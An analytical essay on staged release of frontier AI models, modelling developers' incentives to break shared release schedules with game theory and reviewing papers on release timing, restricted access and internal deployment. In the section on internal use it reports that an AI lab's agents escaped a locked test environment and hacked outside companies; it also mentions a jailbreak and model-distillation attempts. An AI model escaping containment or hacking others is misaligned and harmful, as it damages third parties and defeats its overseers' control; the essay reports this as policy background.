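# Staged release of frontier AI and developers' incentives to defect

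## What is staged release, and what counts as defecting from it?

Staged release is the practice of opening a new AI model in steps. The developer gives a few vetted users access, watches what they do with the model, fixes the problems it can, and only then lets in everyone else. Each step can widen who may use the model, what it will do for them, or which version they get. The practice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, which only a handful of companies can build, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete for the same customers, so a developer that holds a model back for two months has to consider what its rivals will do in that time. In the summer of 2026, several of them began to call for a slower pace. Following the same steps might ease the competition between them, or it might only give each company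 a release date to beat.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) defines staged release as releasing a system gradually over a predetermined time, with gaps between stages for monitoring misuse and studying harms. An early example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Companies now keep most of their strongest models on their own servers and stage access rather than model size. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists the two practices as separate safety measures. The difference matters in practice because a company can revoke access but cannot take back a file that people have downloaded.

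### The steps from training to published weights

A developer first trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through a network and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. It can stage training by choosing when a run starts and how large it is. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it delayed its next model's pre-training (the first large phase of training) from November to January, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

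The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff work with the model before anyone outside has it. Part of that work is building the next model. The company can limit which teams use the model, for what purposes, and how soon after training. Anthropic, for example, is trying out a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve its successors. A model can cause harm at this stage without any customer using it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

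Under restricted access, only vetted users can use the model. Developers can limit which functions they release at this stage as well as who gets access, and Anthropic did both in June 2026. It released Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, to the public and Claude Mythos to trusted organizations. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes Claude Mythos as the same model without the safeguards.

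With general access, anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, but the developer still hosts it and can monitor, patch or withdraw it. Withdrawing the model doesn't undo what a rival has already learned by using it. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges.

Some developers go on to publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it and retrain it, and no one can recall it. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) wanted this to come last, after research papers and then hosted access, once people understand the system's safety better. This order can break down even if the developer means to follow it. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12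 days after the hosted release.

How long each step should last is largely guesswork, although timing is most of what matters in competition between developers. Solaiman found no standard time frame and noted that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Three years later, *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, still faulted existing safety frameworks for governing only whether to deploy or withhold a model, without modelling the timing.

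### Who sets the steps

Much of the literature treats staging as something a developer does to its own product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes this point about three of the works it builds on, including Solaiman's, and proposes that regulators run the access tiers instead. Competitors could also follow a common schedule, with or without a regulator's backing. "Defection" means something different in each of these arrangements, though people often discuss them as if they were the same.

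Suppose one developer decides on its own to stage a release, and a rival ships a comparable model to everyone in the second week. The rival is simply competing, since it has broken no promise. Only the first developer could defect, by skipping stages it had announced, which would let down the customers and officials who relied on the announcement.

A release schedule shared by several developers changes this. It fixes dates or conditions for when each stage may begin, and a developer defects by starting a stage earlier, or releasing more widely, than the schedule allows, whether openly or in secret. The schedule might be a signed agreement or only a shared expectation. So far the industry has relied on expectations. In August 2026 there was no formal agreement to pause or slow down, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). Berkowitz's *AI's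 most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that in September the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. At the end of that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. But at the start of December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, in the words of an Axios article that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

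When pacing is only an expectation, it is hard to tell whether a developer has defected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his call to slow the pace of capability gains on September 12, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, criticizes him for the timing. The release was not a defection by Amodei's own definition, because he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. A rival could reasonably disagree, and no document existed that would settle the matter.

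When a government imposes the stages, defecting means disobeying the government, and the state responds rather than competitors. The United States tried this in June 2026. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the government barred non-US citizens from using it or Mythos. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. OpenAI then previewed its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners and released them to the public on July 9 (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #77*). The Center for AI Safety describes OpenAI as complying with a request, while Fortune (2026) wrote that officials forced the delay. The government directed one company at a time rather than setting a common schedule, and Anthropic complained that other public models helped attackers just as much as the jailbreak (a trick for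 getting around safeguards) that had prompted the restrictions on Fable 5.

Governments can also require a stage without making release depend on its result. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would make a federal evaluation mandatory before release. The evaluator could not block a model, and if the evaluation missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for it. A company that did so would not be defecting.

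### Which breaches outsiders can see

Under a shared release schedule, a developer can get ahead in at least five ways, and others would discover some of them much sooner than the rest.

| Form of defection | What the developer does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Early general release | Opens the model to everyone before the agreed date | All of it, on the day |
| Wider access than agreed | Adds users or switches on functions during a restricted stage | Part of it, often late, through customers and leaks |
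| Publishing weights | Offers the model for download ahead of schedule | All of it, at once, with no way back |
| Hidden training | Starts or enlarges a run that the schedule forbids | Very little |
| Internal use while others wait | Builds the next model with one it has not released | Very little |

Even visible breaches can be disputed. If a model's weights appear online, rivals can see that at once, but they can't easily tell whether the weights were stolen or deliberately leaked.

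The last two rows are the hardest to check. Outsiders have some evidence that Anthropic delayed its training run, but they can't verify the dates. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, which is why Tech Trenches believes that something did move. But the same blogger asks how anyone outside the company would know about the delay, since outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day the run begins. The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because safety work is exempt from it and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work.

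Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the developer. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised it. But the newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

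The detection lag is the time between a defection and the moment when others can see it and respond. It is a few hours for an early release, but for internal use it could be months, or the whole life of the agreement. A schedule that covers only release dates therefore prohibits only the defections that are easiest to catch. A company could comply fully while using its unreleased model to get ahead in developing the next one.

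### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models for this kind of situation. In both, each of two developers can keep to a release schedule or go early. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by going early whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both go early than if both keep to the schedule. In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, a developer does better by going early only if the other goes early too.

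*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, contains a model that produces either game depending on the size of one risk. The essay is about whether to build superintelligence at all, but the same arithmetic applies to releasing early. If both sides hold back, both get 0. If only one goes ahead, it wins W and the other loses W. If both go ahead, each has an even chance of winning, so the prize averages out to 0. Whoever wins has a probability q of losing control of its system. If that happens, nobody collects the prize and both sides lose D.

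If W is 10 and D is 30, values chosen only for illustration, and the chance of disaster is 10%, going early alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. The full table is a prisoner's dilemma (A's payoff comes first in each cell).

| Disaster risk 10% | B keeps to schedule | B goes early |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to schedule** | 0, 0 | −12, 6 |
| **A goes early** | 6, −12 | −3, −3 |

If B keeps to the schedule, A gets 6 by releasing early and 0 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets −3 by releasing early and −12 by waiting. So A releases early, B reasons the same way, and each gets −3 when both could have had 0 by waiting.

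Now raise the chance of disaster to 40% and leave everything else alone.

| Disaster risk 40% | B keeps to schedule | B goes early |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to schedule** | 0, 0 | −18, −6 |
| **A goes early** | −6, −18 | −12, −12 |

This is an assurance game. If B waits, A would rather wait too, because the prize isn't worth the risk. A releases early only because it fears that B will.

The switch happens where going early alone is worth nothing, at q = W / (W + D). With these numbers that is 25%. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, it is 10%. The essay argues against the claim that an agreement makes sense only for people who put the chance of disaster well above 50%. On this model, that claim would be true only if the benefit of winning were greater than the harm of disaster. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of losing cannot by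 itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Distrust can still wreck the agreement, because in an assurance game each side has to be confident enough that the other will cooperate. In the model, at a 40% risk of disaster, A should keep to the schedule if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same. At 30%, A needs to be about 78% sure, and close to the crossover it needs near certainty. A developer that can't see what its rival is training may struggle to be that confident, even if it knows it is in an assurance game.

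### Repeated play, discounting and commitment

Both tables describe a single round, but developers release new models every few months and face the same rivals each time. Repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that releases early in one round can expect the others to stop waiting for it in later ones.

The game in the first table can be repeated, with each round representing one generation of models and the disaster being an accident that the industry survives. If each developer keeps to the schedule until the other releases early, and always releases early after that, a defector gets 6 once and then −3 in every later round, instead of 0 throughout. Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on how much the later rounds count. Economists express this with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative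 to the present one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. With these payoffs, keeping to the schedule is at least as good as defecting if δ is at least 2/3.

The detection lag makes this harder. If the defector can collect its payoff of 6 for four rounds before anyone notices, δ has to be at least 0.90. If a developer believes that the next model will decide the whole contest, its δ is close to zero and no threat about later rounds can deter it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the essay quotes, made roughly this argument against arms control for superintelligence in 2024, saying that "breakout" is too easy and the stakes are too high.

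A commitment to wait is credible if the developer will still want to keep it when the time comes, or can't get out of it. Goodwill at the signing isn't enough, so something has to change the later choice, such as a fine, a court, or an on-site evaluator who will report a breach. In an assurance game, it may be enough that each developer can check on the other. That isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that knows its rival is waiting still gains by releasing its model.

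### What the July 2026 debate called it

In early June 2026 the two leading companies still sounded far apart. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wrote it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. By the end of July both had endorsed the same petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies at one early count. The petition described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that acceleration. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stressed that this was a request to prepare such tools, not to slow down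 yet.

Axios called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. The label predates Axios's use of it and appears in the title of RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Some of the signatories described the same problem. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally, so the companies must coordinate to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

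But companies' unwillingness to slow down alone doesn't show that this is a prisoner's dilemma, because waiting while the rival goes early is a company's worst outcome in both tables. The petition doesn't settle it either. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so they too would sign a call for coordination, and then break the agreement once the others were bound. The two games differ in how a company behaves when it is confident that its rivals are holding back, and a signature doesn't show that. The signatories were also an uneven sample. A little under half came from Anthropic, those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together made up about 4% of the three companies' combined workforce, and xAI was missing.

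The remedy depends on which game the developers are in. If it is an assurance game, they mainly need ways to verify that the others are waiting. In that case, Grace (2026) had a fair point in *An easy coordination problem?* when she asked in April why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who all call the danger huge and imminent, could not simply work something out. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, a conversation among the four executives will not be enough, and somebody has to penalize defection.

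The game may well differ from step to step. Opening a well-tested model to the public two weeks early probably adds little danger for the developer and may win it customers, and much of the harm from any misuse falls on other people. That is close to a prisoner's dilemma, even for a company that sincerely fears superintelligence. An assurance game is more plausible when a company uses an unreleased model to build a stronger successor, because a loss of control would hurt that company along with everyone else. Unfortunately, this is also the step that rivals can see least. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another signatory, wanted to start with this gap by requiring more transparency about frontier training and internal deployment.

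## What does a developer gain by releasing first, and what by holding back?

A developer's temptation to release a model ahead of schedule depends on how much it would earn by going first and how much by waiting. Economists model this choice as a preemption game. Each firm's product gets cheaper or better the longer it waits, but each would also like to reach the market before the other. Preemption means moving early because a rival might otherwise move first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analyzed the two-firm case in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, and a recent preprint applies the same reasoning to AI models.

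### The preemption game

Two identical firms can adopt a new technology whenever they like. The cost of adopting falls over time, each firm sees immediately when the other adopts, and neither can reverse its decision. A firm earns more per year while it has the market to itself than after the other joins.

The game can be solved by working backward. Once one firm has adopted, the other no longer has a rival to preempt, so it waits until the cost has fallen far enough to suit it. Both firms can foresee this, so they can work out what they would earn by leading or following at any date. Very early on, leading earns less than following because adoption costs too much, but later it earns more. The first firm moves at the earliest date when the two earn the same, because if it planned to move any later, its rival would move just before it.

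Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) illustrate this with specific costs and profits in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*. In their example, a firm that was sure of being first would enter at time 11.4. The threat of preemption brings its entry forward to 10.1, and the other firm enters at 13.0. Because entering early is expensive, the leader's total payoff falls from about 611 to about 577, equal to the follower's.

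When two equal firms race to be first, the race eliminates the whole advantage of being first, so neither ends up better off for it. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) describes the result as "excessively" early entry, much earlier than a monopolist would choose.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date, and neither has a reason to adopt earlier. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler rule this out by assuming that a firm's earnings before it adopts don't depend on what its rival has done. That assumption fits AI badly, because the leading developers already sell models and can lose customers when a competitor releases a better one. Joint waiting is therefore possible in principle, even without a contract.

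### The same game with AI models

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) replaces the falling cost with rising quality. The March 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed and is labeled "Preliminary and incomplete". Its model is simple enough to check by hand, and some of the paper's conclusions don't follow from it.

After t years of development a model has quality q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt). Quality climbs quickly at first and then levels off near 1, and γ sets the speed. A developer that releases at time t earns

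profit = e^(−rt) × q(t) × market share

where r is the discount rate, the yearly cost of waiting for money. Market share depends only on the order of release. The first developer gets the first-mover share α, which lies between a half and 1, and the second gets 1 − α. If they release at the same moment they split the market equally.

If γ = 1 and r = 0.1, a developer with no rival keeps working until its model's quality is growing by only 10% a year, which happens after ln 11 ≈ 2.40 years. The model then has quality 0.91 and a discounted value of 0.715.

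With a rival and α at 0.6, a developer that lets the other go first faces no further pressure, so it releases at 2.40 years and earns 40% of 0.715, or 0.286. A developer that leads at time t earns 0.6 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)). This reaches 0.286 at about 0.72 years, so the first release happens then. With α at 0.7, it happens at about 0.38 years.

| First-mover share α | First release (years) | Quality of that model |
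|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.51 | 1.67 | 0.81 |
| 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The effect is strongest when the advantage of releasing first is small. A developer that would get 51% of the market by releasing first, rather than 50%, releases almost nine months sooner. Near the date that would be best for a developer with no competitors, a little more work barely improves the product, so even a small gain in market share from being first outweighs the improvement.

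Qi then accounts for harm to society, which falls as quality rises, and finds that the best time to release for everyone is 2.64 years. This assumes that a better model is a safer one, which is reasonable for blunders and unreliable answers. It is much less reasonable for misuse, since a model that is better at finding security flaws is also better at helping people exploit them.

### Does the second developer rush as well?

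According to Qi, both developers release at the early date, but the preprint's model predicts that only one rushes its release. In the worked example, α is 0.6 and a developer expects its rival to release at 0.72 years. If it releases at the same time, it gets half the market with a half-finished AI model and earns 0.238. If it waits until 2.40 years, it earns 0.286, so it waits. The preprint's own equation for the follower also gives a release date of 2.40 years.

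A two-firm preemption game predicts that releases spread out. This undercuts some of the evidence, because Qi cites four frontier releases within six days in November 2025 as a striking confirmation.

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler explain why entries can bunch together when there are three or more firms. If it is much better to be second than third, firms compete hard for second place, and the second entry comes early. To have the market to itself for a while, the first firm would have to enter even earlier, at a still higher cost. If being alone isn't much more profitable than being one of two, this isn't worth it, and the first two firms enter together. In their example, a lone firm earns 440 a year and three firms earn 150 each. The first two entries coincide if two firms earn 300 each, but not if they earn 240 each.

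Several developers releasing models at around the same time is weak evidence that being first is very valuable. If the releases clustered because each developer was trying to preempt its rivals, that suggests having the market to oneself is worth only slightly more than sharing it with one other firm.

Qi also argues that more competitors mean earlier releases, which would put competition policy in conflict with safety. In the model, the first developer keeps a share α however many others there are, and the rest divide what is left. At α = 0.6, adding a third developer brings the first release forward from 0.72 to about 0.28 years. The release date depends only on the ratio of the leader's share to each rival's, which rises from 1.5 to 3. If the ratio stayed at 1.5, a third developer would not change the date. More competitors may well lead to earlier releases, but the model produces this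 result only because it assumes the leader's share stays fixed.

### How much is being first worth?

Everything so far depends on α, which nobody has measured directly. Evidence on how people choose models, including *Beyond Benchmarks*, a survey published in 2026, suggests that α isn't far above one half, at least for chat.

A developer that releases a month late can apparently still find customers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the 170 active users who gave complete answers used an average of 2.83 platforms, and only 17.6% used just one. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that many apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, also used several models at once. New models there gained users quickly, then levelled off within weeks.

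Some evidence does fit the idea that the first product in a new category keeps an edge. ChatGPT was the most widely used assistant in the survey, and most people who had switched to Gemini came from it. But that advantage comes from starting the market in 2022, and it doesn't show that a developer has to release each new model before its competitors do. The survey's respondents were also unusually tech-savvy, and companies that have built a model into their own software may find it harder to switch.

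*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) offers one way to reconcile these findings. Model rankings change every few weeks, while distribution, proprietary data and customer relationships last longer. A company that already has these can tolerate being second for a while, but one that depends on selling access to its model has more to lose.

Qi's formula also leaves out the most obvious reason to wait, that customers might prefer the better product. The follower gets 1 − α whether its model is slightly better or twice as good. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, let profits depend on the difference in quality and found that the race to enter first can disappear. If customers differ enough in how much they care about quality, one firm enters early with a basic product while the other keeps developing and eventually earns more. The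 early firm might prefer to swap places, but it can't make its rival enter first.

Some developers may want to be first for reasons other than market share. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", where a developer thinks its rivals are careless and that the world is safer if it gets ahead of them. If several developers think this about one another, they all speed up. The paper's example is Amodei's argument that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. But a company can be at the frontier without releasing first, so this argument explains why Anthropic builds powerful models better than it explains when Anthropic releases them.

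### Waiting periods, quality standards and promises

Qi claims that mandatory waiting periods make models worse. According to the preprint, if a regulator requires each developer to announce that its model is finished, freeze it, and wait for a period Δ before release, developers respond by announcing earlier by exactly Δ. The release date stays the same, but the model has had less time in development. With α at 0.7 and a wait of ten weeks, quality would fall from 0.32 to about 0.17.

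Qi's proof implies that developers announce at t*, the original release date, not at t* − Δ as Qi concludes. A developer that announces first at time a earns α × e^(−r(a+Δ)) × q(a). The follower has to wait as well, so its profit shrinks by the same factor, e^(−rΔ). Qi divides both sides by that factor, which removes the wait from the comparison between leading and following, and notes that the original condition is back. Developers therefore still announce at t*, and the public gets the same model as before, ten weeks later.

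If developers could keep improving the model during the wait, only the release date would matter to them, so they would announce at t* − Δ and release at t* with the usual quality. The preprint seems to combine that announcement date with a model that is frozen during the wait, which is a different case. A wait shorter than t* doesn't reduce quality in either case.

Qi says the result requires frozen quality, strong competition, and first-mover benefits that arrive at the announcement rather than at release. The formal model includes the first two, but in it the first mover profits only at release. Adding the third might restore the result. If the leader collects all its profit on the day it announces, perhaps because customers sign contracts then, while the follower still has to wait for release, leading becomes more attractive and announcements move earlier. With a ten-week wait, however,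 they move by only about three days.

If something outside the race fixes the launch date, such as a trade fair, a ten-week wait before release forces the developer to freeze its model the full ten weeks sooner. That may happen in practice, but it has little to do with preemption.

With the error corrected, the waiting period even helps slightly in this example. Releasing at 0.38 years does more harm than good, scoring about −0.59 on Qi's welfare measure. Postponing that release by ten weeks raises the score to −0.58, whereas the preprint reports −1.14. One of Qi's objections to waiting periods still holds: a developer with a frozen model can't act on anything it learns during the wait. A regulator could address that by allowing fixes.

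The argument for minimum quality standards holds up better. If no one may release a model until it reaches the quality that takes 2.64 years to achieve, both developers release as soon as the standard allows, because that is already later than they would have chosen alone. A weaker standard has a side effect that the preprint does not capture because it assumes both developers would have rushed without a standard. At α = 0.6, a standard that takes 1.2 years to meet raises the first model's quality from 0.51 to 0.70. But the second developer now does better by also releasing as soon as it meets the standard, which lowers its model's quality from 0.91 to 0.70.

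Qi also notes that the European Union has struggled to specify its technical standards for AI, and that a vague standard may simply delay release. Taxing developers for the harm they cause would avoid some of this difficulty, but in the example with α at 0.7 it only moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.78 years, because developers still gain from being first.

Developers ignore voluntary commitments that aren't enforced. If the commitments are enforced, both developers can release at 2.40 years and earn 0.358 each, compared with 0.286 in the race at α = 0.6. The preprint assumes that breaches are visible and punished, so its model doesn't cover the hard part, which is detecting and punishing them.

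The example shows which breaches are tempting. Qi considers a developer that abandons the agreement and releases at t*. The developer would earn only 0.286, so it has no reason to release that early. Releasing just before the agreed date would earn it 0.429. In reality a one-day lead wouldn't win 60% of the market, but it seems right that an agreement to wait has to stop developers from releasing a nearly finished model slightly early, since releasing very early mostly hurts the developer that does it.

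### Giving defenders a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit*, from July 2026, comes close to the opposite conclusion, that a lab can do best by holding a model back from most people. It describes a cybersecurity game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and can release a new model to both of the others at once, give it to the defender any number of weeks early, or withhold it from both. The defender then tries to find and patch flaws in software, while the attacker tries to find and exploit them.

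The attacker's job is shorter than the defender's. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Each step has some chance of succeeding in a given week, and a better model raises that chance.

By the paper's estimates, an attacker with Claude Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks on average to find one flaw and build an exploit. A defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch, so the attacker usually wins. An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly 12 weeks, so the defender is usually ahead.

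The defender gains mainly from having a better model than the attacker. When both sides get better models, from GPT-4o up to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender's losses barely change, falling from 13.79 to 13.22. A loss of 1 is the damage from one attack in one week on unpatched software. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, its losses fall to 9.47.

The lab's payoff is

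lab's payoff = defender's welfare − cost of delay × weeks withheld from the attacker

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws and a lab that loses 0.05 for each week of delay, the best head start for the defender is 24 weeks. It saves the defender 3.48, and the lab loses 1.20. Across four successive model upgrades, each tested with 150 random variations in the capability estimates, the lab's best choice was to give some head start in 80–95% of the variations.

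Those percentages are less reassuring than they sound. The weekly success rates are estimates that GPT-5.1 made from benchmark results while playing five different security experts. The random variations reflect how much the five disagreed, so they are a poor test of whether all five were wrong in the same direction. The cost of delay isn't based on data either, although a head start remained the best choice across the range of costs tested.

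The lab in this model also counts the defender's losses fully as its own, which is unusually public-spirited. If it counted less than about a third of those losses, immediate release would be better for it than the 24-week head start.

*The Oracle's Gambit* models only one lab and leaves competition to future work. This is its most important limitation for competing developers, because a rival would make waiting less worthwhile in two ways. The lab would lose much more by waiting if the rival took customers in the meantime, and the benefit would shrink because an attacker could use the rival's model. If a comparable model came out in week 6, the remaining 18 weeks of the head start would protect almost no one.

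Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this second problem. Holding a model back only delays people who have no other way to get similar capabilities. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restricting the model gives attackers the advantage. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some conditions.

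### Restricted access as a business

Both release models above treat a restricted stage as lost income. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the lab loses income every week it keeps the model from the public. In Qi's extension to staged release, a developer that opens its model to a tenth of the market earns a tenth of the revenue. The stage is still useful because the developer learns about risks while few people are exposed to them, but the higher α is, the more the stage costs and the sooner the developer will want to end it.

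A bank or a security company may pay far more for a powerful model than thousands of casual users, and it may pay extra if its competitors can't get the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which the company had extended to more than 200 companies and governments by early June 2026. OpenAI was vetting security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails.

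Choosing who gets early access also gives a developer influence. Security companies want the strongest models in their products, so a developer can help one get ahead of another. Governments with access have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Successes during the restricted stage are good publicity too. Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with the previous model.

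A developer can offer restricted and general access at the same time, as Anthropic could by selling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the public and to its restricted customers. Axios calls this the best of both worlds, since the companies can keep dangerous hacking abilities away from most people and still make money from them.

Axios gives no revenue figures, so it is unclear how much money a restricted release brings in. Even two hundred eager customers may bring in much less than a full public launch would. But a restricted stage costs the developer less than the number of people shut out would suggest, and for a specialized model it could cost almost nothing.

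### What a developer gains from a model it keeps inside

A developer can also benefit from a model it does not sell. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the main internal uses, which include AI research, engineering, producing training data and evaluating other models. All of these can help the developer build its next model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

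Internal use alone is no reason to withhold a model, since a developer can release a model and keep using it for its own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* treats "unreleased" and "internally deployed" as different properties for this reason. A developer gains by withholding a model only if it benefits from others not having it.

A developer that holds a model back might keep rivals from using it to speed up their own research or from training a cheaper copy on its answers. One of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models private to prevent such copying, and to sell smaller models trained from them. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only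 20% expected public release. Interviewees also thought that the need to make money, leaks, and a culture of boasting about capabilities would work against keeping models internal.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from the summer of 2026, makes a commercial case for withholding. A company with a long lead should sell its model at a high price. If several companies are tied, the model itself earns little and the profit is in products built with it. A company with a narrow lead might do best to keep its top model and use it to build software that its customers can't match with older models. OpenAI and Anthropic were in roughly that position at the time.

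Big Technology expects that this strategy would wreck the revenue these companies earn from selling access to their models, just as they prepare to go public. Altman rejected the idea in an interview. The strategy also depends on the developer keeping its lead, because a hidden model loses its value once a rival sells something equally good.

At Qi's discount rate of r = 0.1, a finished model loses about 10% of its value for each year it goes unreleased. Roughly, waiting is profitable if exclusive use of the model is worth more than that to the developer. This threshold doesn't seem hard to exceed for a model that writes a large share of its successor's code, though nobody outside the companies has the figures to check.

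### When holding back is a sacrifice

Suppose a developer considers holding a finished model for two months. With the same discount rate and no rival close behind, waiting costs it about 1.7% of the model's value, or closer to 0.1% if it keeps improving the model in the meantime. But if a rival releases a comparable model during those two months and α is 0.6, the developer's share falls from 60% to 40% and it loses a third of its revenue. At α = 0.52, which may be more realistic for chat assistants, it would lose about 8%.

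Holding back hurts a developer almost entirely because a rival might release first, so a developer with a comfortable lead gives up very little by waiting. A faster developer should be able to wait longer because its rival can't credibly preempt it, though Qi claims that this makes it race harder. If the rival develops at half the speed and α is 0.6, the leader can wait until about 1.14 years instead of 0.72, and it earns 0.364 instead of 0.286. Elsewhere in the preprint, Qi also predicts that a developer with a big jump in capability will take longer to release.

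A developer loses most by holding back when it is level with its competitors, sells mainly to customers who rarely switch, and has no profitable way to use the model while it waits. Such a developer will be tempted to release as soon as it suspects that a rival is about to. A developer that is ahead, charges selected customers for early access, and uses the model to build the next one may be doing what it would have done without a release schedule.

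This makes it hard to judge how committed a developer is from a delayed release. It also creates a problem for anyone designing a release schedule. Developers will find it easier to keep to a schedule that postpones general release but allows restricted sales and internal use, partly because they give up so little. They would give up more under a limit on internal use, which is the step outsiders can see least.

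## How can splitting a commitment into stages keep rivals to it?

When developers have agreed to wait, each has most to gain by releasing a finished model slightly before the agreed date. A classic answer to this kind of temptation is to divide the agreement into small steps. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960) describes two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and because both know this, neither wants to pay first. Schelling's solution is for them to pay in many small contributions.

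If two parties take turns sending each other $10,000, neither can lose more than $10,000 to a cheat. A cheat also gives up the rest of the exchange to save one small payment. Schelling thought many agreements hold only because the parties value future dealings more than what they would gain by cheating today. Splitting a single bargain into stages creates those future dealings. It doesn't protect the last payment, since nothing follows it, and if everyone knows which stage is last, that can give them a reason to cheat much earlier.

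In Schelling's Red Cross example, a cheat can keep only the current $10,000, but a developer in the restricted stage of a release schedule can skip every remaining stage and open its model to everyone. Splitting the schedule into more stages doesn't reduce the head start this gives it. The damage depends on how quickly the other developers notice and release their own models.

### How patient does a developer have to be?

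Suppose a developer earns b per stage while everyone keeps to the schedule. If it defects, it earns a larger amount, d, per stage until the others notice m stages later. The agreement then ends and the defector earns nothing more. Each stage counts p times as much as the one before it, so p works like the discount factor δ.

Keeping to the schedule is worth b + bp + bp² + …, which adds up to b / (1 − p). Defecting is worth d for m stages, or d × (1 − p^m) / (1 − p). The developer does at least as well by keeping to the schedule if

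p^m ≥ 1 − b/d

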